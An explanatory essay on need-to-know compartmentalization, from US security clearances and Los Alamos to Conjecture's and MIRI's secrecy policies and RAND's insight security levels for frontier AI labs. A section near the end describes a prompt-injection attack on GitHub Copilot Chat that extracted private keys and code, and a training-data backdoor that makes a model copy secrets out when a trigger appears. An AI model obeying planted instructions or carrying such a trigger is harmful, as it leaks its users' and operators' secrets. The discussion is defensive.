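# Need-to-know compartmentalization of sensitive research in AI labs and safety organizations

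## What need-to-know means and how security clearances apply it

Under a need-to-know rule, a person in an organization gets a piece of sensitive information only if their own work requires it, however trusted they are. Armies and intelligence services have long used this rule. Some companies that build advanced AI and some AI safety organizations now apply versions of it to their own research staff. The restricted information usually comes from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build.

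*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives an example set at an imaginary AI company. The training team has found a recipe that brings a model to a given level of ability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, needs to understand how the savings depend on the data so she can decide what data the company should prioritize next. With no restrictions in place, she asks a colleague on Slack, who pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who breaks into any one of those employees' accounts now has a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Under a need-to-know rule, Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data but doesn't share the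 recipe.

In this example, Chen can do her job either way. But the head of the training team has to judge what her job requires, and could be wrong. Most disputes over need-to-know are about this kind of judgment.

Organizations that want a firmer rule than a manager's discretion set up compartments, each a defined body of information with its own list of people allowed to see it. AI safety researchers also use the term "infohazard" for information that could cause harm if it spreads. Conjecture, an AI company that wrote an infohazard policy in 2022, uses the term for information that speeds up the building of very capable AI.

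### Why an insight is harder to guard than model weights

Chen's recipe is an algorithmic insight, a technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include model designs, training methods, data-cleaning methods and ways to run a finished model cheaply in this category. They exclude raw data, knowledge already public, and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

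Weights are files that a lab can keep on a small number of servers, and RAND's earlier benchmarks for protecting weights bar them from laptops even at a fairly basic level of security. Insights are harder to contain because the same recipe may exist in code, internal documents, chat messages and its developers' memories. A lab that locks down the code must still guard against leaks through the documents and the people.

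Important insights can be compact. One example is the attention mechanism at the core of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Experts at a 2025 RAND workshop thought that an insight of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Stealing an insight may only require remembering it, whereas stealing weights requires moving a large file out of a guarded system. Of the 44 methods of attack in the RAND catalog, six are specific to insights, including drawing staff out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and exploiting what former employees know. The workshop's participants worried most about human sources of this sort, including employees who reveal something by accident.

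Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The gains can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some insights keep their value for years, but others lose it within weeks as rivals find them independently. A restriction on sharing an insight may therefore stop being useful within months and only slow people down.

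Many techniques are useful only if a broad group of engineers can apply them, but each additional person who knows a technique could leak it.

### How US security clearances work

The US government's system for classified information probably has the most developed written rules for need-to-know. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials classify information by how much harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need that particular information.

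A security clearance is eligibility for access to classified material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), nobody can apply for one independently. An agency first decides that a job requires access, and the jobholder or recruit submits a detailed application. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Department, check the person's background. Federal officials then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, finances, drug use and criminal conduct. In fiscal year 2019, the fastest 90 percent of cases took an average of 125 days for Secret and 172 days for Top Secret. Checks continue after someone receives a clearance, increasingly through automated searches of records.

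Next, the employee signs a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which they promise never to disclose classified information to an unauthorized person. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, explains the agreement to new signers in its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*. The contract gives the government firmer grounds for civil or disciplinary action against anyone who breaks it.

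Vetting and the signature concern the person, but need-to-know depends on both the person and the specific information, so it must be decided again for each new request. The order defines it as an official finding that someone must have particular classified material to carry out, or help with, a legitimate government task. In daily practice, whoever already has the material makes this decision. ISOO instructs the holder to confirm the other person's identity, clearance and need to know before sharing anything. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know* guidance, staff also have a duty to limit what they ask for.

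A clearance by itself therefore gives no right to see anything. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at the Top Secret level, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a clearance opened every file at its level, one disloyal person among those 1.4 million could read every Top Secret file. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Access to Classified Documents* also tells the agency's staff that nobody has a right to classified information because of their grade or position. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but need-to-know still applies to them. The order lets agencies waive need-to-know for a few groups, chiefly historical researchers and former presidents, vice presidents and senior appointees.

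The government adds compartments for its most sensitive material. These are extra restrictions on access, not a fourth level of classification, although people often describe them as "above Top Secret." Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods. According to the Department of Commerce's *Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI)*, a department employee must need the information for the job, hold a Top Secret clearance, get approval from the department's intelligence granting agency and sign a separate nondisclosure agreement. Under U.S. Army procedure, people gaining access for the first time also state aloud that they understand their responsibilities and then sign a document in front of a witness.

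Special access programs, the other main kind of compartment, protect particular projects. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create one. They may do so only if a statute requires it, or if they find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that the normal rules for its classification level are not enough. Under the order, they must also keep each program's membership reasonably small and review the program every year.

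The same order sets some limits on secrecy. Officials must set a date or event for declassification, usually within 10 years and, with narrow exceptions, no later than 25. They may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Employees who think a classification is improper can challenge it and appeal to an interagency panel, and the order forbids retribution against them. A private lab is not bound by these limits and may keep a technique secret simply to stay ahead of its rivals.

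### The Manhattan Project

The best-known use of need-to-know in a research program was in the project to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran it, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing more. He also believed that compartments made scientists more productive by keeping them on their assigned tasks and away from interesting problems elsewhere in the project.

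J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, thought compartmentalization could not work for designing the weapon itself, because a result in chemistry or metallurgy might overturn the physicists' plans. He secured permission for scientific staff to discuss the whole problem inside the laboratory, including at a regular colloquium. In return, they accepted isolation on a remote mesa in New Mexico, mail censorship, and strict limits on travel. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. In effect, the Army treated the laboratory as one large compartment and left most of its interior open to the scientists.

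Two stories from the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, suggest that the stricter rule could make work less safe and slower. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what their product was for, and they were storing it in ways that risked an accidental nuclear reaction. The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They did not know that uranium dissolved in water can react in much smaller quantities. The plant's engineers fixed the problem only after Los Alamos insisted on explaining the physics. In the other story, young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations without knowing their purpose. Feynman recalled that after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they went from three problems in nine months to nine problems in three months. Feynman was recalling these events decades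 later, and the soldiers had also improved their methods, so the figures don't reliably measure the effect of telling them the purpose. The Oak Ridge case is more troubling because the people deciding what the workers needed to know did not know enough to decide well.

### Leaks by vetted insiders, and failures to share

Los Alamos, where scientists talked more freely, also had a spy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British delegation, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945. British officials had vetted him, and the Americans had accepted their word. His case does not prove that Groves was right, because Fuchs worked on implosion, the method for detonating that bomb, and would have known its central secret under even the strictest compartments. He also passed on what he had learned about a method of enriching uranium during an earlier assignment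 in New York. Need-to-know can limit a traitor to what he learns in his own job, but that gives little protection when the job itself involves the central secret.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency and held a Top Secret clearance, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million. No one's job requires reading that many documents, and the agency had a need-to-know rule, but its computer systems gave an administrator far more access than the rule allowed. Its vetting had not predicted what he would do. U.S. Marine Corps guidance describes the rule's purpose as limiting the damage from a trusted insider who goes bad, and attributes much of the harm in several espionage cases to lapses in applying it. Snowden's defenders would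 reject that description of him. Among the programs he exposed was the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized it.

The strongest official criticism of need-to-know came from the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. By early 2000 the CIA knew that one of the future hijackers had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI did not start looking for them until late August 2001. Legal barriers between intelligence work and criminal investigation, and confusion about them, were partly to blame. But the Commission also objected to need-to-know itself, because it depends on someone predicting who will need a piece of information. An analyst cannot explain why they need a fact they have never heard of. Incentives made the problem worse, since officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for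 sharing too little.

The Obama administration's order, issued five years later, keeps need-to-know as a condition of access but also directs agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to everyone who meets the conditions. It generally lets one agency pass material to another without asking the agency that produced it.

### Measured effects of secrecy on research

Anecdotes like these cannot establish how much secrecy slows research, and there are few good measurements. One of the best is in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), a study of a wartime program in the US. The Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors could not disclose an affected invention or receive a patent on it. The government lifted some orders early and most on November 30, 1945.

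Gross's study relies on that common end date, which meant that an application from 1940 could stay secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same technical class and filing year, and checked whether the gap between them changed with the length of the secrecy. He used citations in later patents to measure follow-on work. Among companies without wartime research contracts from the government, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than permanent forgetting. Companies that received many secrecy orders in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there. This effect lasted through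 1960 and was concentrated among small companies and those without contracts.

The secrecy seems to have worked. Gross tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books jumped only in 1945.

Applying these results to compartments requires some care. The orders blocked communication between companies, not between colleagues, and they also withheld patent rights, so part of the damage may reflect lost profits rather than lost information. The effect on citations also does not appear in the full sample, and Gross found no detectable effect for companies that had war-research contracts. Those contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with others in the war effort, especially military suppliers. This may be why their inventions show no loss, which would mean that secrecy does much less harm when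 the right people have access. But the contractors also had the government as a paying customer, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

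## Conjecture's 2022 infohazard policy and secrecy at safety organizations

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022. It was a for-profit company that studied large language models to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built language models and released them for anyone to use.

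Leahy thought that even an alignment company was almost certain to make dangerous discoveries. He argued that poor alignment might be one of the main limits on how useful existing models were. If so, a method that made a model do what people wanted could also make it more powerful.

Leahy had already seen at EleutherAI how hard such findings were to contain. The group never had a rule of publishing everything, and he thought it had done well at holding some discoveries back. But its members worked in public, which limited how much they could keep to themselves. At Conjecture he wanted staff to keep new work private by default so that they had time to decide whether to release it, because they could not take it back once it had spread.

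### One project under the policy

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, bound employees, interns and outside collaborators. It applied only to information that could advance artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Staff could not use it to hide things that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture's secrets had no expiry date, unlike classified information in the US.

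The policy gave five examples of hazardous leaks. Three were leaks of code, a technique or a theory that lets people train AI systems faster. The other two involved techniques that were already public. Staff were not to reveal that Conjecture had used such a technique to speed up training, or even that it was interested in doing so, because this would draw more attention to the idea.

Conjecture classed every project as secret, private, or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. Whole groups, such as all of Conjecture or another safety organization, could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one. Conjecture told staff to avoid the private level where possible because its boundaries were vague. It also preferred to restrict whole projects rather than single ideas, since people can keep track of a few secrets more easily than a hundred. It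 accepted that this would hide some harmless material.

Suppose that Ruth, a researcher at Conjecture, is studying how a small language model stores facts and notices that it learns twice as fast when its training data is in a different order. She must treat the idea as hazardous until she has checked, so she takes it to the infohazard coordinator, chief executive Leahy, who knows about every secret and private project. If she asks him to make the work a secret project, he has to agree unless he can justify refusing. Even without such a request, new projects that could conceivably advance capabilities start out secret.

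Ruth, who will lead the project, and Leahy discuss what it covers, what she has already written down, who knows about it and who should. They write an access list of everyone who knows. The same document records any facts that the members have agreed to share more widely, and everything else about the project is secret. Ruth moves her notes to a folder that only the people on the list can open. Conjecture recognized that the list was itself a small security risk, but thought the company could not coordinate without one.

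Ruth may tell colleagues only that she works on something secret. Ideally they would not know how many secret projects exist or who works on them. She and her collaborators share information by talking where they can, because written messages leave copies. Conjecture also warned staff that Google Docs keeps deleted text in a document's history.

A month later, Ruth wants Tom, an engineer, to test the method on a larger model. She tells everyone on the access list and gives them a chance to object. Leahy decides if anyone objects. He can also veto Tom when nobody objects, but he is supposed to do so only if he knows something the others don't.

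At a conference, a researcher from another organization mentions an idea similar to Ruth's. Ruth may listen, but she can't discuss her own work, even if they may never meet again.

Eventually the method looks less dangerous than Ruth feared. To make the project private, she needs the agreement of every member and of Leahy. To make it public, she needs every member's agreement again, plus that of a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was considering the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as these outsiders, but had not yet confirmed anyone. Making a private project secret was much easier than releasing it, since it took only the coordinator's agreement and, in most cases, the project leader's.

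If Ruth deliberately told an outsider about the method, Conjecture would dismiss her immediately. Leahy would decide whether she had done it on purpose, and everyone who knew the secret could see how he reached his verdict. The same penalty applied to senior leaders. If Leahy were the suspect, Alfour would judge the case. Alfour was also next in line as coordinator, followed by Black. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version on the company's website, gives the line of succession by job title, from the chief executive to the research leads.

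Conjecture's policy mainly targeted accidental leaks, and the company left protection against spies to later rules. It wanted staff to report mistakes quickly so that it could improve the policy, and it promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith unless the leak was especially serious.

### Being honest about having secrets

Conjecture asked its staff to practice what it called "meta-honesty." They did not have to volunteer that they were keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they had to admit that they were following a policy that hid some information and explain why.

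The accompanying advice was slightly at odds with this, since it recommended that staff usually talk about other work and avoid implying that infohazards existed. If someone at a conference asks what Ruth is working on, she can describe her public projects. She may add that the company has secret ones, but she doesn't have to.

In September 2022, Chana Messinger and Andrew Critch proposed a useful standard for such cases, the "onion test." A person or organization passes if each layer of what it reveals doesn't mislead anyone about the layers it hides. An organization that says "some of our work is secret" passes easily. One that lists its public projects passes only if listeners don't conclude that the list is complete, and Ruth may not be able to tell whether they have.

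One reader of the policy suggested that Conjecture prepare approved statements about its capabilities and let staff rehearse them. Colleagues who knew the secrets could check in advance what someone could learn from each statement, which is hard to do in the middle of a conversation.

### How much compartments help

Conjecture justified its limits on sharing information internally with a calculation. If each person keeps all of the company's secrets with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* people all keep them with probability *pⁿ*. With 30 people, the chance that nobody leaks is 74 percent when *p* is 99 percent, 21 percent when it is 95 percent, and 4 percent when it is 90 percent. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak.

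If each person has a 99 percent chance of keeping the secrets, though, all 30 would keep them about three times out of four. The calculation doesn't specify a period, which matters a lot. If 99 percent is each person's chance for one year, the chance that all 30 keep the secrets for five years is only 22 percent.

The calculation also doesn't measure what compartments achieve. Suppose a company has 30 employees and six equally valuable secrets. Each employee has a 95 percent chance of never leaking, and anyone who leaks gives away everything they know. The company can tell everyone everything, or divide the staff into six groups of five and give each group one secret. It can also add a 31st person, a coordinator who knows all six secrets.

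| Who knows what | Chance of at least one leak | Expected share of secrets lost | Chance of losing all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 people know every secret | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Five people know each secret | 79% | 23% | about 0.01% |
| Five people and the coordinator know each secret | 80% | 26% | 5% |

In this example, compartments make each leak expose much less, but they don't make a leak less likely, because the same 30 people still have something to leak. Five people now know each secret, so the chance of it leaking is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Adding the coordinator raises that chance only slightly, but the coordinator accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk of every secret leaking at once.

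These figures depend on assumptions that often won't hold at real companies. Colleagues influence each other's habits, so leaks may cluster. If they do, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than if leaks were independent, but a bad episode can expose several projects together. A hacker who breaks into a shared server may get every project's files, regardless of who is authorized to see them. Secrets also differ in value. If one of the six is far more valuable than the others, the number of people who know it matters most.

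Compartments may affect how reliably people keep secrets, too. Someone with one secret to remember should make fewer mistakes than someone with six, but Conjecture also warned that stress and isolation could make people more likely to talk. The calculation leaves out research that doesn't happen because the right colleague never heard about a problem.

### Objections to the policy

Readers of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, generally welcomed it but expected it to be slow. The most detailed criticism came from a commenter at Lightcone, which runs the forum, who worried that a coordinator with power over many projects but little daily contact with them would delay them all. Ruth's team, for example, might wait weeks for an answer about Tom and later realize that he could have saved them two months. The commenter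 proposed requiring an answer the same day on whether to share a private project with someone, within two days on adding a person to a secret one, and within five working days on a change of level.

The commenter also expected the outside reviewers to cause delays, stretching a consultation that should take days into months, and suggested asking them to commit in advance to voting within a month or so.

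The same person thought Leahy would find it hard to plan strategy if nobody else knew all the secrets, since he could not discuss the whole picture with anyone. They suggested letting two people know everything. This seems sensible, but in the illustration above, a second coordinator would raise the expected share of secrets lost from 26 to 30 percent and the chance of losing all six from 5 to about 10 percent.

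Another commenter noticed that the unanimity rule made a secret's level harder to lower as more people learned the secret, because each of them had a veto. By the policy's own arithmetic, if each member independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a release, a group of five agrees 59 percent of the time and a group of 30 only 4 percent. The most widely known secrets are also the most likely to leak, so the company gains the least from continuing to restrict them. The commenter wanted the number of people who must agree to grow more slowly than the group. The Lightcone commenter preferred to have one person own the decision, perhaps with a way for several members together to block it.

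A third complaint was that the policy described a process but gave staff little help in judging which ideas were dangerous. Beyond the five examples, the rules left that judgment to project leaders and the coordinator. The accompanying advice was also somewhat inconsistent. A new project that could "conceivably" lead to capabilities progress was supposed to start as secret, but a researcher on a public project could openly discuss an experiment with a small chance of boosting capabilities if it also helped alignment, and nobody specified how small that chance had to be. Ruth could reasonably have decided either to keep her first hint of faster training secret or to discuss it openly.

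I think this last objection is the most serious.

A coordinator who responds slowly can speed up, but no procedure will protect the right information if the people applying it can't recognize what is dangerous. Conjecture seems to have known its rules were incomplete, since it promised to write better guidelines for assigning levels after some months of use. The shorter version of the policy omits that promise.

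### What became of the policy

Conjecture planned to discuss the rules with all staff every quarter. One reader asked for a public update after six months, but noted that an honest update might leak information. The company does not appear to have published the results of any review.

Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), published in November, reports briefly on the policy. By then the rules were binding on all employees, and the company still intended to keep hazardous findings in compartments even as it began publishing other research faster. The retrospective gives no figures on secret projects, leaks or delays, so outsiders cannot judge how well the rules worked.

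The retrospective was clearer about the policy's effect on other organizations, which was small. Conjecture had published the policy partly so that others would adopt something similar. Two organizations with matching rules could talk more freely because each would know what the other would keep secret, and coordinators on both sides would have access to joint projects. Many people said they supported the idea, but four months after publication no other organization had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted one privately.

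### MIRI's earlier rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had adopted a different form of secrecy almost four years before Conjecture. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares explained that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default," meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

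The rule covered a new line of research that MIRI had started in 2017. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are hard to understand. MIRI wanted to find a different foundation that would make AI systems easier to understand and align from the beginning.

Soares could not predict whether success would also help people build more powerful AI. He thought an insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers so that users know how large an error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish an insight of that kind. But an insight might also resemble probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of the machine learning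 methods that can. Releasing that kind might be dangerous, and it could take years to find out which kind MIRI had. Soares therefore favored delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

He also expected secrecy to help the researchers think. He and his colleagues had noticed that they avoided ideas whose possible effects on capabilities they had not yet worked out. Under the new rule, they could share an idea with one another and assess its danger only before releasing it more widely. MIRI had tried this at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, and researchers reported thinking more freely. These reports are weak evidence, because they came from people who already favored the idea and because a retreat also removes other distractions.

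MIRI's announced policy mainly restricted sharing information outside the organization, much as the Army did at Los Alamos, while Conjecture's also restricted sharing between colleagues. The difference may have been smaller in practice, since some former MIRI staff later described secrecy inside the organization too.

The rule was also meant to save the time researchers spent explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, few of whom Soares thought would benefit. He acknowledged that it would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get feedback, raise money and work with people elsewhere who cared about the same problems. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but thought the research would still go significantly faster overall.

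Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed." Neither he nor Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, partly because it was moving too slowly. Some staff who had worked on it were leaving. MIRI still kept most of its other research nondisclosed by default, although it had published some work, including new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents. MIRI later described the following years as a period of reorienting and exploring other options.

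Soares was unsure whether the research failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He did not list secrecy as a possible cause, and ambitious basic research often fails even when done openly. But outside researchers had not seen the technical details, so they could not help him identify the right explanation or learn which approaches to avoid.

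## How frontier labs divide access to algorithmic insights

Conjecture and MIRI were small organizations, and at Conjecture one person could know every secret. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, have far more staff and more secrets worth stealing. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published a detailed scheme for protecting frontier labs' algorithmic insights. It has five insight security levels (ISLs), each intended to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before, and relies heavily on compartments from the third level up.

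The levels are benchmarks and do not describe any particular lab. RAND doesn't recommend a level, because the right one depends on what an insight is worth and who might try to steal it.

### How RAND set its levels

The RAND team consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The team also held eight individual interviews. Experts rated how feasible each method of attack was for five classes of attacker and how well defenses could counter it. The team then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

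Most of the experts specialized in security. Only one had expertise in AI research, and only one in AI safety. The levels are therefore a better guide to what might stop an attacker than to how well researchers could work under them.

The experts worried most about leaks through people. They judged several attacks feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, such as using passwords that staff had left exposed or learning secrets from former employees. They agreed that labs need to compartmentalize insights but disagreed about physical protection. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals essential for stopping hostile states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were worth the money.

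Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How it divides access to insights |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | No compartments; any employee can read any team's work |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Compartments with codewords, access lists, their own nondisclosure agreements and monitored transfers |
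| ISL4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| ISL5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, suppliers and staff for the most sensitive compartments |

RAND is more cautious about the top level than about the others. It says only that a lab at ISL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations.

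### Dr. Chen's request at each level

Dr. Chen, the researcher in RAND's example, needs to know how the savings from another team's training recipe depend on the data.

At ISL1, her company has good ordinary security, including encrypted messages and two-factor login. She can open the other team's files and read the whole recipe, and so can an attacker who takes over her account or any other employee's.

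At ISL2, an informal need-to-know rule applies, so an employee outside the training team gets only that team's summary and can't open its files. An attacker who takes over her account gets the summary and her own team's work.

At ISL3, the recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE and Chen's work belongs to one called SUMMIT, names chosen to reveal nothing about the contents. ALPINE's owner approves her request, and a researcher on its access list writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary travels through a logged channel, where monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything before. An attacker using Chen's account would still get the summary, but requesting material from several other compartments could expose them because the pattern is unusual.

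At ISL4, two members of ALPINE must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark identifying her as the recipient, so the company can trace the copy if it leaks. Her computer also tracks any document she makes from the summary and restricts where she can send it. An attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't decrypt ALPINE's files. But the summary is on SUMMIT's servers, so RAND slightly overstates the protection when it says that such an attacker learns nothing about ALPINE.

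At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who can see that it exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it on a storage device to a handover point under a two-person rule. No network connects the compartments, so an attacker who wants the recipe has to break into ALPINE's building or recruit someone who works there.

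Chen receives roughly the same summary at every level from ISL2 up, so the higher levels add little protection if an attacker takes over only her account. They mainly protect against attackers who can break into whole systems and employees who try to collect secrets from several teams. They do much less against a disloyal member of ALPINE who already knows the central secret, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

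### How AI assistants can bypass compartments

Giving an AI assistant access to every team's files can undo a lab's separation of those files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools could reveal one compartment's contents to people in another.

Suppose Chen's company has an assistant that can search every team's code. She asks it to help her write a program for selecting training data, and it suggests settings copied from the recipe. Chen has followed the rules and may not realize where the settings came from. An attacker with access to her account could ask the assistant about the recipe and learn more than the summary contains.

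The solution depends on how the assistant got the information. If it searches files to answer questions, the company can limit each search to files that the person asking may open. That doesn't work if the company trained the assistant on the recipe, because the information is then in the model's weights and there is no separate file to lock. The company would have to keep the recipe out of the training data or restrict the assistant to people who may see the recipe. From ISL2 onward, RAND similarly recommends that staff review any use of sensitive insights as training data and that the resulting model stay within the same security boundary.

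Permission checks alone are not enough. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that let attackers extract access keys and code from other people's private projects. The attack used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the assistant will read. An assistant tricked in this way may still pass the permission checks, because it is acting for a user who is allowed to open the files.

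At ISL4, RAND would bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using AI assistants that send data to outside vendors. But a lab's own assistant can carry information between compartments, so the lab needs to decide what each AI system may access, as it does for its staff.

Security staff at frontier labs told RAND about a more elaborate threat, in which an attacker could tamper with a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase or date, then copies secrets to a less secure place. Compartments would limit the damage only if the model itself had limited access.

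### What labs say about their own rules

Labs publish little about which employees may know what. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not disclose some of its measures because it did not want attackers to know about them. He confirmed that Anthropic used a two-key system for model weights, so that no one could access them alone. He thought the company's security would stop most attacks, but not one by a very determined state.

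Two-key access protects weights rather than insights. Amodei described his own habit of restricting access to insights before he co-founded Anthropic. Around 2017, he wrote a document arguing that AI progress depends mainly on a few factors such as computing power, data and model size. He showed it to only a few people, and showed some other documents to almost no one. He was partly inspired by Leo Szilard, a physicist who kept his early ideas about nuclear energy secret. Amodei had no formal need-to-know rules and relied entirely on his own judgment.

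In a 2025 statement about its partnerships with governments, OpenAI says it invests in protection against insider threats and uses a "zero-trust architecture," in which computer systems check each request for access, even from inside the company's network. This design can enforce a need-to-know rule, but someone still has to decide who needs access to what information.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines security levels for model weights from 0 to 4. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that DeepMind admitted to being at level 0. He still thought DeepMind might have the best security of any lab, because it could use Google's infrastructure.

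### What reporters and outside experts say

The most specific account of compartmentalization at a frontier lab is a July 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), unnamed people close to the company told the newspaper that OpenAI had tightened control of sensitive information and made staff vetting stricter.

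OpenAI reportedly used a system called "information tenting," which let employees work only on projects for which they had specific permission. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of o1, codenamed Strawberry. People working on the model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company also introduced biometric checks, such as fingerprint scans, and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

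Codenames and project-by-project access resemble parts of ISL3. But the reports do not show that OpenAI had reached that level, which also requires measures such as monitoring transfers between compartments and screening new employees.

The reasons for the changes are less clear. OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 but moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Internal compartments would do little to prevent this, because a rival can collect answers as an ordinary customer. According to the industry news site Design & Reuse, a spokesperson told the Financial Times that the changes were not a response to any single incident. The o1 example partly supports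 this, since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, before DeepSeek released its model.

Wilkins suggests in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI could also have been reacting to a domestic rival, Meta, which was reportedly offering some OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million or more.

Labs are hard to compare from the outside. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing the second of RAND's levels for protecting weights and moving toward the third. She thought a few might have begun on the fourth and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a task force that works with the industry on reaching the fifth level, but she stressed that no lab had published this information. Her estimate is also weak evidence of how labs protect insights, because a lab can guard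 its weights closely while staff discuss their methods freely. In 2026, RAND thought many developers had probably adopted most of the measures in its two lowest levels for insights.

### How labs differ from the clearance system

Labs can copy the government's compartments more easily than the institutions that support them.

Labs can't vet researchers the way the government does. A lab can pay for background checks, which RAND recommends from ISL3, but it lacks the government's investigators and access to official records. Sending every researcher through the government's process would take months, and some insights lose their value sooner than that. Clearances are also generally limited to US citizens, and Thiergart says that an extremely high proportion of labs' technical staff are not citizens.

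Leaking classified information can lead to prison. Labs usually have to rely on dismissal or a lawsuit to punish leaks, although stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. In 2025, US prosecutors brought new charges against a Chinese national who had allegedly uploaded technical files from a major American technology company and then left to start his own. Such leaks are much easier to prove when someone copied files than when they made a remark at a party.

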